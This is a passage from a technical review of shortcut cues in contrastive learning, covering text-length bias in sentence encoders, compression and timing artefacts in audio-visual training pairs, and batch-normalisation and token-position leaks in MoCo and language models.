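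This is still a classification result. It shows that encoders pick up length when it is useful for the task, but not that length is useful in ordinary contrastive training on text, where paired texts may differ in length and share plenty of content.

### The elongation test

Testing directly for length bias requires changing a text's length without changing its meaning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, did this by joining many copies of a text end to end. Older search methods that represent a text by the relative frequency of its words give the long version exactly the same vector as the original, and an ideal encoder would too.

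Xiao and colleagues trained MiniLM, a small language model, on pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, using InfoNCE with the other questions in the batch as negatives. The questions had 14 tokens on average, and 98.5% had fewer than 30. The researchers then repeated both texts in a pair 100 times and compared the pair's cosine similarity before and after.

| Pair of questions | Original | 100 copies of each |
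|---|---|---|
| "What is NLP?" and "What is computer vision?" | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| "What is natural language processing?" and "What is computational linguistics?" | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Two unrelated questions thus became almost as similar as two related ones had been. The whole distribution of scores also moved up on STS-b, a standard set of sentence pairs for measuring similarity. For MiniLM without the contrastive training, the scores moved down.

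The test measures a bias but does not show whether MiniLM used length to match the Quora questions. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often duplicate questions had similar lengths. Repeating the text also takes the encoder far outside its training conditions, since almost no training question reached 30 tokens. The researchers found that the trained model's embeddings pointed in widely different directions for texts of ordinary length but in similar directions for elongated ones. Contrastive training had apparently spread out the embeddings only for texts of the lengths it covered.

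### Why repetition changes the embedding

Xiao and colleagues traced the effect to attention and to the marker token at the start of each text, which the copying does not repeat. The same kind of token could reveal a protein's length. Let $l_c$ be the exponential of the marker's attention score and $l_w$ that of word w. With m copies of the text, the total attention to all copies of the word is

$$\frac{m\,l_w}{l_c+m\sum_v l_v}=\frac{l_w}{l_c/m+\sum_v l_v}$$

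where the sum runs over the words of the original text. As m grows, the marker's term shrinks towards zero and every word receives more attention.

For example, suppose the marker originally gets 20% of the attention, the most important word 50% and all the other words together 30%. After 100 copies, the shares are 0.2%, 62.3% and 37.4%, so the important word gains more (12.3 percentage points) than the other words combined (7.4). Xiao and colleagues conclude that lengthening a text draws all tokens further towards the dominant words, and that the effect builds up from layer to layer.

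Contrastive training already pulls the tokens of a text together. In their earlier paper on isotropy, Xiao and colleagues found that in one contrastively trained model, the tokens of a sentence had an average similarity of 0.83 to the sentence's embedding, after subtracting the similarity of random tokens. The embeddings of words such as "the" and "of" tended to move toward those of the words that carry the meaning. In the elongation experiment, repeating a text further raised the similarity within it in the trained MiniLM and lowered it in the untrained one, as expected from the derivation.

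However, the derivation is weaker than it looks. Copying leaves the ratio between the important word and the others at 5 to 3, so the important word gains more only because it started with more. The only real change is that the marker loses influence. Ten copies would already reduce the marker's share to 2.4%, so if the derivation is right, most of the effect should appear within the first few copies. The derivation also covers only tokens within one text, so it does not explain why two texts about different subjects should become more similar.

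It also assumes that a token's position hardly matters. To check this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the words of one sentence in each STS-b pair and measured how much the distribution of similarities changed. For a version of MiniLM, the divergence (zero means no change) fell from 0.766 to 0.258 after contrastive training, so position mattered much less but still had some effect.

### LA(SER)³: matching a text to its elongated version

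The correction, called LA(SER)³, pairs each training text with an elongated positive, which is the same text repeated a random number of times, up to a limit of 256 tokens. A 10-token sentence may appear up to 25 times and a 50-token sentence up to five times. The length of the positive is then a poor guide to the length of the original, since 100 tokens may be ten copies of a 10-token sentence or two copies of a 50-token one. This weakens length as a cue and exposes the encoder to a wider range of lengths.

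Xiao and colleagues evaluated LA(SER)³ on 14 search datasets from the BEIR benchmark. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. For MiniLM trained on Wikipedia sentences, the average rose from 0.126 with SimCSE to 0.182 with LA(SER)³. The gain was much smaller when the training data was MS MARCO, a collection of web passages (0.118 to 0.127). When they used a random sentence from each passage instead of the first one, the score fell from 0.113 to 0.101.

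A variant for longer documents repeats the first sentence and matches it to the rest of the document. It raised the average from 0.192 to 0.209.

The gain seems to come from varying the length rather than from long training texts. Repeating every text exactly twice gave 0.152, while repeating texts a random number of times gave 0.178, even with a limit of 64 tokens. These results fit the idea that LA(SER)³ removes a length cue, but they would also fit if repetition made the matching task harder in a useful way, as other modifications of the input can.

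With BERT, a larger language model, the improvement over SimCSE was greatest where documents were long. On SciFact, whose documents average 214 tokens, the score rose from 0.249 to 0.432, but it did not change on a dataset with documents of about 50 tokens. On the short sentences of STS-b, the score fell slightly, from 76.9 to 75.6. Xiao and colleagues do not report the elongation test for the corrected encoders, so the search scores are only indirect evidence that the bias became smaller.

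### Brevity bias in search

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) later tested encoders used for search in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They wrote 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. For each question, they compared the sentence that contained the answer with a document that began with that sentence and continued with other text from the article. The encoders scored the single sentence significantly higher. The answer came first in both versions, so its position cannot explain the difference.

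This is the opposite direction from the elongation test, in which longer texts became more similar. The difference is what fills the extra space. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text "pollutes" the embedding because the encoder has to fit everything into one vector. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give a formula for this. If an encoder averages k sentence vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity between each sentence and the result is

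$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

where C is the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences. Repeated sentences have C = 0 and the similarity remains 1. For ten unrelated sentences with C = 1 it falls to 0.32. A question with a similarity of 0.8 to the answer sentence, and none to the other nine, would then have a similarity of only 0.25 to the document. Real encoders do more than average, but this is enough to produce a strong preference for short texts without any length cue in training.

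Gao and colleagues also lengthened every sentence in a collection up to tenfold, either by repeating it or by adding other sentences, and checked whether a search still found the same nearest neighbour. With repetition, it almost always did. When they added the sentences that followed or random ones, it did so only about 70% of the time, and less often as the texts grew. They argue that the drop comes mostly from mixed content rather than length. This conflicts with *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which found that embeddings of longer texts cluster together and attributed this to attention.

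The repetition result is compatible with the elongation test. Gao and colleagues lengthened all candidates by the same factor, so a general rise in similarity could leave their order unchanged. A search over real documents compares short candidates with long ones, so a shift in similarity that depends on length can change their order.

Many readers would prefer the shorter of two texts that both contain the answer, so an encoder that does the same is not necessarily at fault, but it is at fault if it ranks a short text without the answer above a longer one that has it. Fayyaz and colleagues tested for this by pairing a short text that repeated the subject's name but lacked the answer with a longer one that had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Six encoders ranked the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases, and two other models did so in about 8%. The test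 combines brevity with position and repetition, so it does not isolate the effect of length. The texts are also artificial. For example, one places the sentence about a video game's publisher inside a text about a Nigerian town.

*Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether rewriting the question reduces retrieval models' bias toward short documents. This was the strongest of four biases across six models, with an average t-statistic of 15.6 (the mean difference in scores divided by its standard error). When a language model rephrased the question, the t-statistic fell to 6.6, but the correlation between document length and score fell by only 10%, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from noisier scores. Searching with an invented answer passage instead of the question reduced the t-statistic only to 11.1 but cut the correlation by 56%.

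These models date from 2021 to 2023, and the bias is not universal. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) found no significant length bias in the newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B on a collection of 56,718 passages, but a model that keeps one vector per token favoured longer passages. That model scores a passage by finding the best match for each word of the question and adding up the match scores. Each token's vector depends only on earlier tokens, so appending text leaves the existing vectors unchanged and can never lower the score.

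None of these search results is evidence of a matching shortcut. Length could help an encoder match questions to documents only if a question's length predicted the length of its document. An encoder that simply favoured short documents would gain nothing on average, because a document's length alone does not indicate which question it belongs to.

Training data may nevertheless shape the bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, found that encoders favoured whichever part of a document had most often contained the answer in training, and that balanced data reduced their sensitivity to position by 56–87%. A similar experiment for length would train encoders on the same questions, once with answer documents of skewed lengths and once with balanced lengths. It would have to keep the answer's position fixed, because position and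 document length are easily confounded, as *PosIR* (2026) points out for earlier studies of search.

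## Video and sound: timing artefacts in how pairs were sampled

Video provides matching pairs without labelling, because the picture and sound of the same moment belong together. To build the pairs, software cuts short clips from longer recordings, and where it cuts can leave a trace that a network detects. This trace comes from the sampling code and the file format and, unlike the length of a protein or a text, is unrelated to the content.

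### The 0.04-second grid

In *Objects that Sound*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained a network called AVE-Net on 263,000 ten-second YouTube clips of musical instruments, singing and tools. AVE-Net takes one video frame and one second of sound and predicts whether they belong together. An image encoder and an audio encoder each produce an embedding, and the prediction depends only on the distance between the two embeddings. This is a yes-or-no version of the matching task, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy if true and false pairs are equally common.

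To make a positive pair, the software picked a random frame and took one second of sound centred on it. The videos had 25 frames per second, so the midpoint of the sound always fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. The obvious way to make a negative pair is to take a frame from one video and any one second of sound from another. The midpoint of that sound can fall anywhere, for example at 3.217 seconds, between the frames at 3.20 and 3.24.

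A listener would not notice the difference, but the network apparently learned to detect it. Arandjelović and Zisserman suspect that it used traces of MPEG compression or of resampling. For example, AAC, a common audio format, usually compresses sound in blocks of 1,024 samples. At 48,000 samples per second, the 0.04-second grid spacing is 1,920 samples, so sounds cut on the grid can begin at only eight positions within a block, while freely cut sounds can begin at any of the 1,024. An encoder that detected traces of the block boundaries could recognise many of the freely cut sounds as negatives.

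This cue is in the sound alone. With InfoNCE, a feature of only one partner does not help, but AVE-Net's positives and negatives came from two different sampling rules, so the sound helped predict whether a pair was positive. The audio encoder only had to move off-grid sounds away from all images. For example, if every image embedding had a value of 0.3 in one coordinate, the encoder could give on-grid sounds 0.3 and off-grid sounds −0.3 in that coordinate, which would add 0.36 to the squared distance of every off-grid pair.

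With the leak, AVE-Net judged 87.6% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.9% once the negatives came from the same grid as the positives. Arandjelović and Zisserman also tested retrieval, using an image or a sound to find related images or sounds. The corrected network had an nDCG over the first 30 results of 0.561 when it searched for sounds with an image and 0.587 when it searched for images with a sound, compared with 0.407 for random results. The network trained with the leak was consistently 1–2% worse at retrieval.

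Together, these two results are strong evidence of a shortcut. Moving a sound by at most 0.02 seconds hardly changes what can be heard in it, so the off-grid negatives were no easier to reject by their content, yet the network made almost a third fewer errors with them. If it had done so by recognising more instruments, retrieval should have improved too. Detecting the grid does not help in the retrieval test, because each sound there surrounds a frame and so lies on the grid.

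Either result alone would be much weaker evidence. Higher matching accuracy could mean better embeddings, and a drop of 1–2% in retrieval could be chance variation between training runs. A more direct check would be to take the network trained with the leak and test it on negatives from the grid. Its accuracy should fall sharply if it relied on the cue.

The small loss in retrieval also suggests that the network still learned much of the content. If it had detected off-grid sounds perfectly, it would have rejected nearly every negative and scored close to 100%. It scored 87.6%, so it must have missed the cue in many pairs.

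Matching accuracy can also rise without a leak and without improving retrieval. When Arandjelović and Zisserman gave the network 25 frames instead of one, accuracy rose to 84.7%, and when they added optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves, it rose to 84.9%. Retrieval with optical flow stayed about the same (0.558 and 0.588). They suggest that the network matched changes in motion to changes in sound, such as fingers moving on a guitar, and so relied less on recognising the guitar. That motion is real content, and synchronising sound with video requires it, but for retrieval it works as a shortcut.

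The correction was a small change to the sampling code, which now takes the sound for a negative pair only from times that are multiples of 0.04 seconds. An earlier network, L³-Net, had avoided the problem because its training shifted the sound at random by up to a second in both positive and negative pairs. Arandjelović and Zisserman point out that random shifts would not suit a model that has to learn exact timing.

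### Predicting where a clip was cut

Audio-visual synchronisation means finding how far a video's sound runs ahead of or behind the picture. In *Sparse in Space and Time*, Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a model to choose among 21 offsets, from −2 to +2 seconds in steps of 0.2. They took five seconds of picture and five seconds of sound from the same nine-second clip, with a known shift between them. The model is trained as a classifier, not contrastively, but it also has to relate two inputs in time.

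Compression can leave traces that reveal the offset between picture and sound. If traces in the picture show that it starts 1.0 second into the clip, and traces in the sound show that it starts at 1.8 seconds, the model can subtract to get 0.8 seconds without connecting the sight of a tennis stroke to its noise.

Iashin and colleagues tested for such traces by training a small network, ResNet18, to predict where a random five-second piece began in a ten-second clip. The 50 possible starting points were 0.1 seconds apart. The content of a piece does not indicate where it began, so without such traces accuracy should stay at 2%, or 10% if the network gets five guesses.

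For the picture, they used videos in ProRes, which compresses each frame separately, and converted copies to two common formats. For the sound, they generated random noise so that no content could help, saved it in a lossless format, and then converted it to AAC at three sampling rates.

| Input | Format | Correct start | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | MPEG-4 Part 2 | 27.2% | 77.1% |
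| Picture | H.264 | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| Picture | ProRes | 2.7% | 13.4% |
| Sound | AAC, 44.1 kHz | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| Sound | AAC, 22.05 kHz | 23.0% | 74.3% |
| Sound | AAC, 16 kHz | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Sound | Lossless, 22.05 kHz | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Either | Chance | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The likely cause in the video track is the spacing of key frames, which are stored as complete images. With the default settings of ffmpeg, the usual conversion software, MPEG-4 Part 2 stores a key frame every 12 frames and the 11 in between as differences from it. H.264 spaces its key frames less regularly, depending on the scene.

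The network could use a 12-frame rhythm to work out where in the cycle a piece begins, but not which cycle it is in. If the stored video has ten frames per second, the 50 starting points fall into 12 groups of four or five. Knowing the group would give 24% accuracy with one guess and 100% with five. The measured accuracies of 27.2% and 77.1% don't match these exactly, but the gap between one guess and five is similarly large.

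Iashin and colleagues do not know why AAC reveals the starting point, but one possible explanation is the point's position within a block of 1,024 samples. At 44.1 and 22.05 kHz, each of the 50 starting points has its own position within a block. At 16 kHz, a step of 0.1 seconds is 1,600 samples, and the 50 points share only 16 positions, so block position alone could give at most 32% accuracy. This would explain only part of the benefit of a lower rate, since accuracy had already dropped to 23.0% at 22.05 kHz. The size of the leak may still depend on the spacing of the cuts as well as the sampling rate, so a team that cuts its clips differently should repeat the test with its own settings.

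Iashin and colleagues recommend H.264 instead of MPEG-4 Part 2, and sound at 16 kHz. Separately compressed frames and lossless sound would be safer, but requiring them would rule out YouTube, the source of many research datasets. Sound sampled at 16 kHz cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz. Converting an MPEG-4 Part 2 file to H.264 afterwards does not solve the problem, so for LRS3, a collection of recorded talks, the team went back to the original YouTube videos. They also cut both pieces from within the nine-second clip, because padding at the edges could have provided a clue to the offset.

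The network scored 2.9% on lossless noise, which contains no compression traces, so the 2.5% for H.264 in the table is no sign of a leak. The 6.3% for AAC at 16 kHz is about three times chance, which suggests that the recommended setting reduces the leak but does not remove it.

A high score on the impossible task proves that a cue is available, but not that a synchronisation model uses it. A low score does not rule out a cue, because a larger network might find traces that ResNet18 missed. AVE-Net's results are stronger evidence that a model uses such a cue, because both matching and retrieval changed.

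### Predicting sound from sound

Recording equipment can also leave traces. *MERLOT Reserve* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on the frames, subtitles and sound of 20 million YouTube videos. Training hides a quarter of the text and sound segments, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the model must pick out each hidden segment's encoding from many others in the batch.

Early in the project, the team found that predicting sound from other sound, or pictures from other pictures, gave a low training loss but poor representations. They suspect the model learned imperceptible features, such as the exact type of microphone or the colour fringes produced by a camera lens (chromatic aberration). An earlier image model had exploited chromatic aberration.

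Each of the final model's batches has 1,024 videos with 48 stretches of sound each, or 49,152 candidates. A model that used such a feature to recognise only the recording would narrow these to the 48 from the same video. Its loss would fall from 10.8 to 3.9, a reduction of 64%, although it would find the right stretch only about 2% of the time.

Zellers and colleagues changed the masks so that the model never has to predict sound when it receives sound. Each video now appears in two versions:

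- In one, the model receives frames and subtitles and predicts the hidden text and sound.
- In the other, it receives frames and a mixture of subtitles and sound, but predicts only hidden text.

The microphone is then no longer a direct cue. The frames might still carry some information about it, because a phone's camera and microphone come as a set, but that information would identify a recording much less directly.

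Another leak came from the timing of the subtitles. YouTube displays each word on average about 0.1 seconds before the speaker says it, and gives no end time, so pauses are hard to locate. A word can therefore be assigned to one stretch while part of its sound lies in the next. If the model receives a stretch of sound that ends with the word "pasta", but the subtitles place that word in the hidden stretch, the model can fill it in just by recognising the spoken word. According to Zellers and colleagues, early models readily exploited this overlap.

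They corrected it in two steps. First, they used 2,000 videos with more accurate transcripts to train a small network that adjusts the timing of each word by up to about 0.3 seconds. Second, they made the masking more conservative. When the model has to predict sound, any word within 0.125 seconds of the hidden stretch is also hidden. When the model receives sound and has to predict text, it gets 80% of the stretches next to a hidden one as text instead, so that their sound cannot reveal the missing word.

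The evidence for the microphone explanation is weaker than the evidence for the 0.04-second grid. Zellers and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and their ablations compare only versions in which sound never predicts sound. In these, learning from sound raised accuracy on questions about film images, a test without sound, from 69.7% after pretraining on pictures and text to 70.4% with sound as a target and 70.7% with sound as both input and target. A direct test of the explanation would check whether the early model's embeddings could be used to identify the microphone, and whether its matching accuracy fell when all the candidates came from the same recording.

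### Artefacts in newer datasets and models

Recent reports of similar artefacts come mainly from deepfake research. A deepfake detector classifies videos as real or fake instead of matching pairs, but its training data can have the same flaw as AVE-Net's first negatives, with one class processed differently from the other.

In FakeAVCeleb, a widely used dataset, videos with both fake picture and fake sound start with several milliseconds of silence that the real videos lack. According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), supervised detectors, which learn from both real and fake videos, use this silence to tell them apart.

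*DeepFake Doctor* counted only silences of at least 20 milliseconds and found them in every type of manipulation that involves fake sound. All the fake speech in the dataset came from a single synthesis method.

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) proposes unsupervised learning as a way around such shortcuts. A self-supervised model that never sees a fake during training cannot learn that silence indicates one, and *DeepFake Doctor* describes such models as unaffected by it. Contrastive training on real videos could therefore avoid this shortcut, which affects classifiers, but it may still pick up traces that the picture and sound of real videos share.

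In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) found another cue that can be measured without examining the content. On the 1M-Deepfakes dataset, file size divided by duration separated real from fake videos with an AUC of about 91%, where 50% is chance. On FakeAVCeleb it reached about 86%, though on a test set of only 140 videos. On a third dataset, DFDC, file size alone performed at chance.

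The cause may be an extra round of compression for the fakes, but Astrid and Foteinopoulou could not confirm this. It is also unclear whether detectors use the cue, because they receive decoded pictures and sound, not the file size. Still, the common safeguard of testing on a second dataset may not expose this kind of shortcut. Simple classifiers that learned the relation between file size and duration on 1M-Deepfakes reached an AUC of about 85% on FakeAVCeleb, so a detector that relied on the same processing differences could appear to generalise.

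A shortcut may also compete with timing cues instead of arising from them. In an artificial experiment in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a coloured blob moved in one of eight directions, and the direction determined the sound. During training, each direction also had its own colour, which was visible in every frame. When the colours changed, the model's output reflected the motion with 52% accuracy, down from 100%. Chance was 12.5%, so the model had learned something about motion but relied heavily on colour. A training method that required consistent output when only the colour changed kept accuracy at 100%.

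The risk from compression traces has probably grown for models that match sound to video, because newer methods often take negatives from the same video. *Synchformer* (Iashin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) trained encoders with InfoNCE on segments of 0.64 seconds, with 14 segments from each of two videos in a batch. An encoder that recognised only the video would narrow 28 candidates to 14. To narrow them further, it has to tell apart moments of the same video, and a trace of the starting time would help it do that.

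*SALSA-V* (2025), which generates sound for silent video, relies on negatives from the same video for the same reason. The paper argues that very large batches contain too many easy negatives from other videos, so the model learns general meaning instead of precise timing. It uses 16 kHz audio, in line with the 2022 recommendation, but that rate is also common for its type of audio encoder.

According to *CineDub* (2026), a system for dubbing films, Synchformer is widely used to extract visual features for generating sound. If its encoders had learned a compression trace, the generators built on them would receive features that partly describe the file format. Synchformer's 0.64-second segments may offer some protection. At 16 kHz, each segment is exactly as long as ten AAC blocks, so every segment would begin at the same position within a block, and the model could not use that position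 to tell segments apart.

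## Leaks inside the network: batch statistics and token position

A cue can also arise inside the network, even if the files contain no artefacts and the software cuts every clip correctly. Some layers give an embedding information that is not in its input, such as which other inputs were in the batch or a token's position in its sequence.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a layer that keeps the values inside a network on a common scale, which speeds up training. A network computes many features of each image. For each feature, the layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² over the whole batch, including all positions within each image, and replaces every value x with

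$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two learned numbers then stretch and shift the result in the same way for every input.

A batch normalization layer's output for one image depends on the rest of the batch, whereas most other layers process each image separately. If an image has the value 5 and the other three images in the batch have 1, 3 and 7, the layer turns the 5 into 0.45. If the other three have 6, 8 and 9, the same 5 becomes −1.26.

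After training, the network normally uses fixed averages collected during training instead of the current batch's statistics, so an image's embedding does not depend on the other images in the batch. Information about those images is absent in real use, which makes this a case of leakage.

### How a batch can identify the partner in MoCo

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a method that learns from images without captions. It takes two random crops of each image. One encoder turns the first crop into an embedding called the query, and a second encoder turns the other crop into a key. The query encoder is trained to make each query more similar to its own key than to the keys of other images, called negatives. The negatives come from a queue of up to 65,536 keys from earlier batches, so MoCo can use many of them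 with batches of only 256 images. The key encoder is a slowly moving average of the query encoder, which keeps old and new keys comparable.

Eight processors share each batch, and each one normalises its own 32 images. Without precautions, a query is normalised with the same 31 other images as its key, though the crops differ. The keys in the queue were normalised with different images.

An invented example shows how batch statistics can reveal the right key. Suppose each processor has four images, and each image has two values of some feature, one from its subject and one from an empty corner. The corner's value is always 0 before normalisation, so it becomes −μ/σ.

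| Group of images | Subject values | Mean | Standard deviation | Corner after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.5 | 2.96 | −0.845 |
| Their keys (other crops) | 2.2, 3.8, 6.1, 7.9 | 2.5 | 2.93 | −0.852 |
| Earlier keys, first group | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.0 | 3.20 | −0.625 |
| Earlier keys, second group | 5, 5, 6, 8 | 3.0 | 3.12 | −0.961 |

The corner's value in the queries, −0.845, is much closer to −0.852 than to the values in the older keys, even though the corner contains nothing about the subject. An encoder that copied the corner into its embedding could identify the key from the current group.

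One feature would not be enough to tell apart the 2,048 groups of 32 keys that make up a queue of 65,536. But ResNet-50, which He and colleagues used, normalises more than 26,000 features. No negative in the queue belongs to the current group, so encoders that reliably recognised the group would find the right key every time.

The trace can be small at first. *On the Importance of Asymmetry for Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) examined a later version of MoCo that already included a precaution against the leak. It reports that computing the statistics over 256 images instead of 32 reduced the variation in an image's embedding by only about 2%. Without the precaution, the loss rewards encoders for amplifying this small effect.

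### The effect on MoCo and the shuffling remedy

He and colleagues trained MoCo with and without their correction and plotted the first 80 epochs (passes through the data). They also measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the labelled images with the closest embeddings, could recognise what the images showed. Without the correction, matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, but the classifier's accuracy soon began to fall.

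MoCo corrects this leak by changing which images each key is normalized with. For the key encoder, it shuffles the batch before distributing it among the processors, then restores the original order after encoding. It does not shuffle the batch for the query encoder. On average, only about four of the 31 other images in a query's group end up in the same group as its key, so the two sets of statistics are nearly unrelated. The method needs several groups, since shuffling the images within a single group leaves the mean and variance unchanged.

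The comparison is strong evidence that the batch statistics caused the failure, because only the shuffling differed. He et al. were more cautious about the mechanism, writing that the statistics "can serve as a 'signature'" of the group.

A version of the method that used a memory bank supports this explanation. The memory bank stores a key for every image from the last time it was in a batch, so a query and its key are computed alongside different images. This version did not have the problem.

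The other version took its negatives from the current batch and failed as MoCo did. This failure is a little harder to explain, because the other images in a query's group also carry the group's signature. With 256 images split across eight processors, the signature would only narrow the candidates from 256 to 32. The encoders would still need some image content to find the right one, but crude features such as colour may be enough to tell 32 images apart.

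### The same leak with labelled data

The leak does not require a contrastive loss. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, repeated an earlier experiment in which every group of 32 images contained two images from each of 16 classes. A classifier trained on these groups did well on new images grouped the same way, but very poorly when images were grouped randomly or BatchNorm used fixed averages. It had learned to use the presence of another image of the same class in each group.

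They found a more realistic case in Mask R-CNN, a network that proposes regions of an image and identifies the object in each. When each processor handles one image, all the regions in a group come from that image and contain information about one another. The table shows the average precision of the detected boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Statistics at test time | Average precision |
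|---|---|---|
| Regions of one image together | Fixed averages | 30.7 |
| Regions of one image together | Current image | 41.5 |
| Regions shuffled among processors | Fixed averages | 41.7 |
| Statistics shared by all processors | Fixed averages | 41.7 |
| No normalisation in this part | Not applicable | 41.1 |

The drop from 41.5 to 30.7 does not prove a leak on its own, because fixed averages can also hurt a model that has no leak, especially if it trained on very small groups. But the shuffled run also had one image's worth of regions per processor and used fixed averages, and it scored 41.7. The drop therefore came from which regions shared a processor rather than from the number of regions.

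A similar test would work for a contrastive model. If its matching accuracy falls sharply when both encoders use fixed averages, the model may depend on the batch. A second run with shuffled groups can test whether the other examples in each group are the cause.

### Other remedies

One alternative is layer normalisation, which rescales each example using the mean and variance of its own features, so the output contains no information about the rest of the batch.

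In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2020) used batch normalisation in a model that predicts the embedding of one image patch from other patches. This made large versions of the model worse at classification. They suspect that the batch statistics gave the model information about patches it was not supposed to see. Adding layer normalisation raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

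*Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (Rivière, Joulin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with speech. Batch statistics leaked information between the past and the future of a recording, and the paper describes the matching task as trivial with batch normalisation. With layer normalisation, the error rate in telling speech sounds apart fell from 13.0% to 12.0% across speakers and from 9.6% to 8.7% within speakers. A better prediction network then lowered the two rates to 9.3% and 6.8%, so the leak was not the model's main weakness.

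Another remedy keeps batch normalisation but computes the mean and variance over all processors together. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) uses this in SimCLR, a method that takes its negatives from the current batch. All candidates then share the same statistics, so the model can no longer use them to identify the partner.

This is less suitable for MoCo because its negatives come from earlier batches, whose statistics still differ from the current batch's. Averages over 256 images vary less than averages over 32, so the signature is fainter, but the query and its key still share it.

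Moving averages avoid this problem. In *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues use current-batch statistics in the query encoder and long-run averages in the key encoder. Only the query then carries a clear trace of the other examples in its batch, and a feature present in only one of the two embeddings does not help match them. With the usual settings, the current batch contributes about one part in 10,000 to the mean that the key encoder uses. *Momentum^2 Teacher* (2021) also uses moving statistics in the key branch.

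Cai and colleagues compared several remedies in MoCo. They trained each version for 100 epochs, then trained a simple classifier on its embeddings using 10% of the ImageNet labels.

| Normalisation in MoCo | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation without a remedy | 52.5% |
| Statistics shared by all processors | 53.3% |
| Shuffled keys | 54.4% |
| Moving averages for keys | 55.8% |
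| Group normalisation | 49.3% |
| Instance normalisation | 46.5% |

The order of the first three rows is expected if shared statistics only weaken the signature in MoCo, though differences of about one point could partly be chance. Closing the leak may not explain the entire lead of moving averages. Cai and colleagues also use them because the key encoder's weights are themselves averages and may not fit the statistics of a single batch.

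Group and instance normalisation compute their statistics from each image separately, so they remove the leak completely, yet they did worse than plain batch normalisation. A drop in accuracy after a correction therefore does not rule out a leak, because the new layer may have disadvantages of its own.

The leak also had a small effect here, lowering the final classification score by about two points compared with shuffling. A team that looked only at that score might not have noticed anything wrong.

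### Batch statistics in transformers

Most current encoders are transformers, which normally use layer normalisation, so their main layers do not leak batch statistics. The other remedies still matter for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, and for transformers that include some batch normalisation.

Chen, Xie and He (2021) describe such a model, MoCo v3, in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. The small networks on top of its transformer, which produce the embeddings for the loss, have batch normalisation in every layer. Unlike the original MoCo, it has no queue and takes its negatives from a batch of 4,096 images, so shared statistics would suit it better.

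Batch normalisation can also improve accuracy when used in the transformer itself. In MoCo v3, a version of the largest model with batch normalisation reached 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.1% for the standard version. However, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) presents a related method, DINO, that works without any batch normalisation, and adding batch normalisation to its final layers made little difference.

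Batches of related inputs are still common outside transformers. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026) examines a system that combines camera images from several agents, such as vehicles. Its encoder has 75 batch-normalisation layers and processes all the agents' views of a scene together. The system is not contrastive, but a contrastive model with the same layout could use the batch statistics to identify which views belong to the same scene.

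### Token position in a language model

In transformers, token position is another source of leakage. Transformers need information about token order, so each token's vector usually also reflects its position. This can reveal a protein's length, and it can make a contrastive task trivial when the candidates are at different positions.

That happened in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026). Greedy local learning divides a network into blocks and trains each with its own loss, so computers holding different blocks do not have to send error signals back to one another. Usually, a small extra network predicts the next token from a block's output, and the block learns from the prediction errors.

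Moon and colleagues tried a contrastive loss instead. They split a language model with about 125 million parameters into two blocks. An additional network took the first block's output at one token and had to pick out that block's output at a later token. The negatives were the block's outputs at other tokens in the same sequence.

Each position occurs only once in a sequence, so the model can solve this task without using the text. To find the output five tokens after position 100, it only has to recognise position 105.

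With sequences of 4,096 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of log 4,096, or 8.3. The contrastive loss fell to about 0.09 at its lowest and was 0.28 when the researchers stopped the run. A loss of 0.28 corresponds to a probability of about 76% for the right candidate.

The language model as a whole learned very little. Its next-token loss on new text was 7.33, compared with 2.77 for a model trained normally. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 and 16 equally likely tokens, respectively. Moon and colleagues concluded that the block had learned to encode position but no content.

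The same choice of negatives had worked well for speech. When van den Oord and colleagues drew all negatives from the current recording, a classifier on the learned features identified 65.2% of speech sounds correctly, close to their best result of 65.5%. Moon and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, because the convolutional encoders in such models do not carry absolute position.

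### Why position alone cannot beat log B

To remove the position cue, Moon and colleagues took the negatives from the same position in other sequences. If the target is at position 105, all B candidates are at position 105, one from each sequence in the batch.

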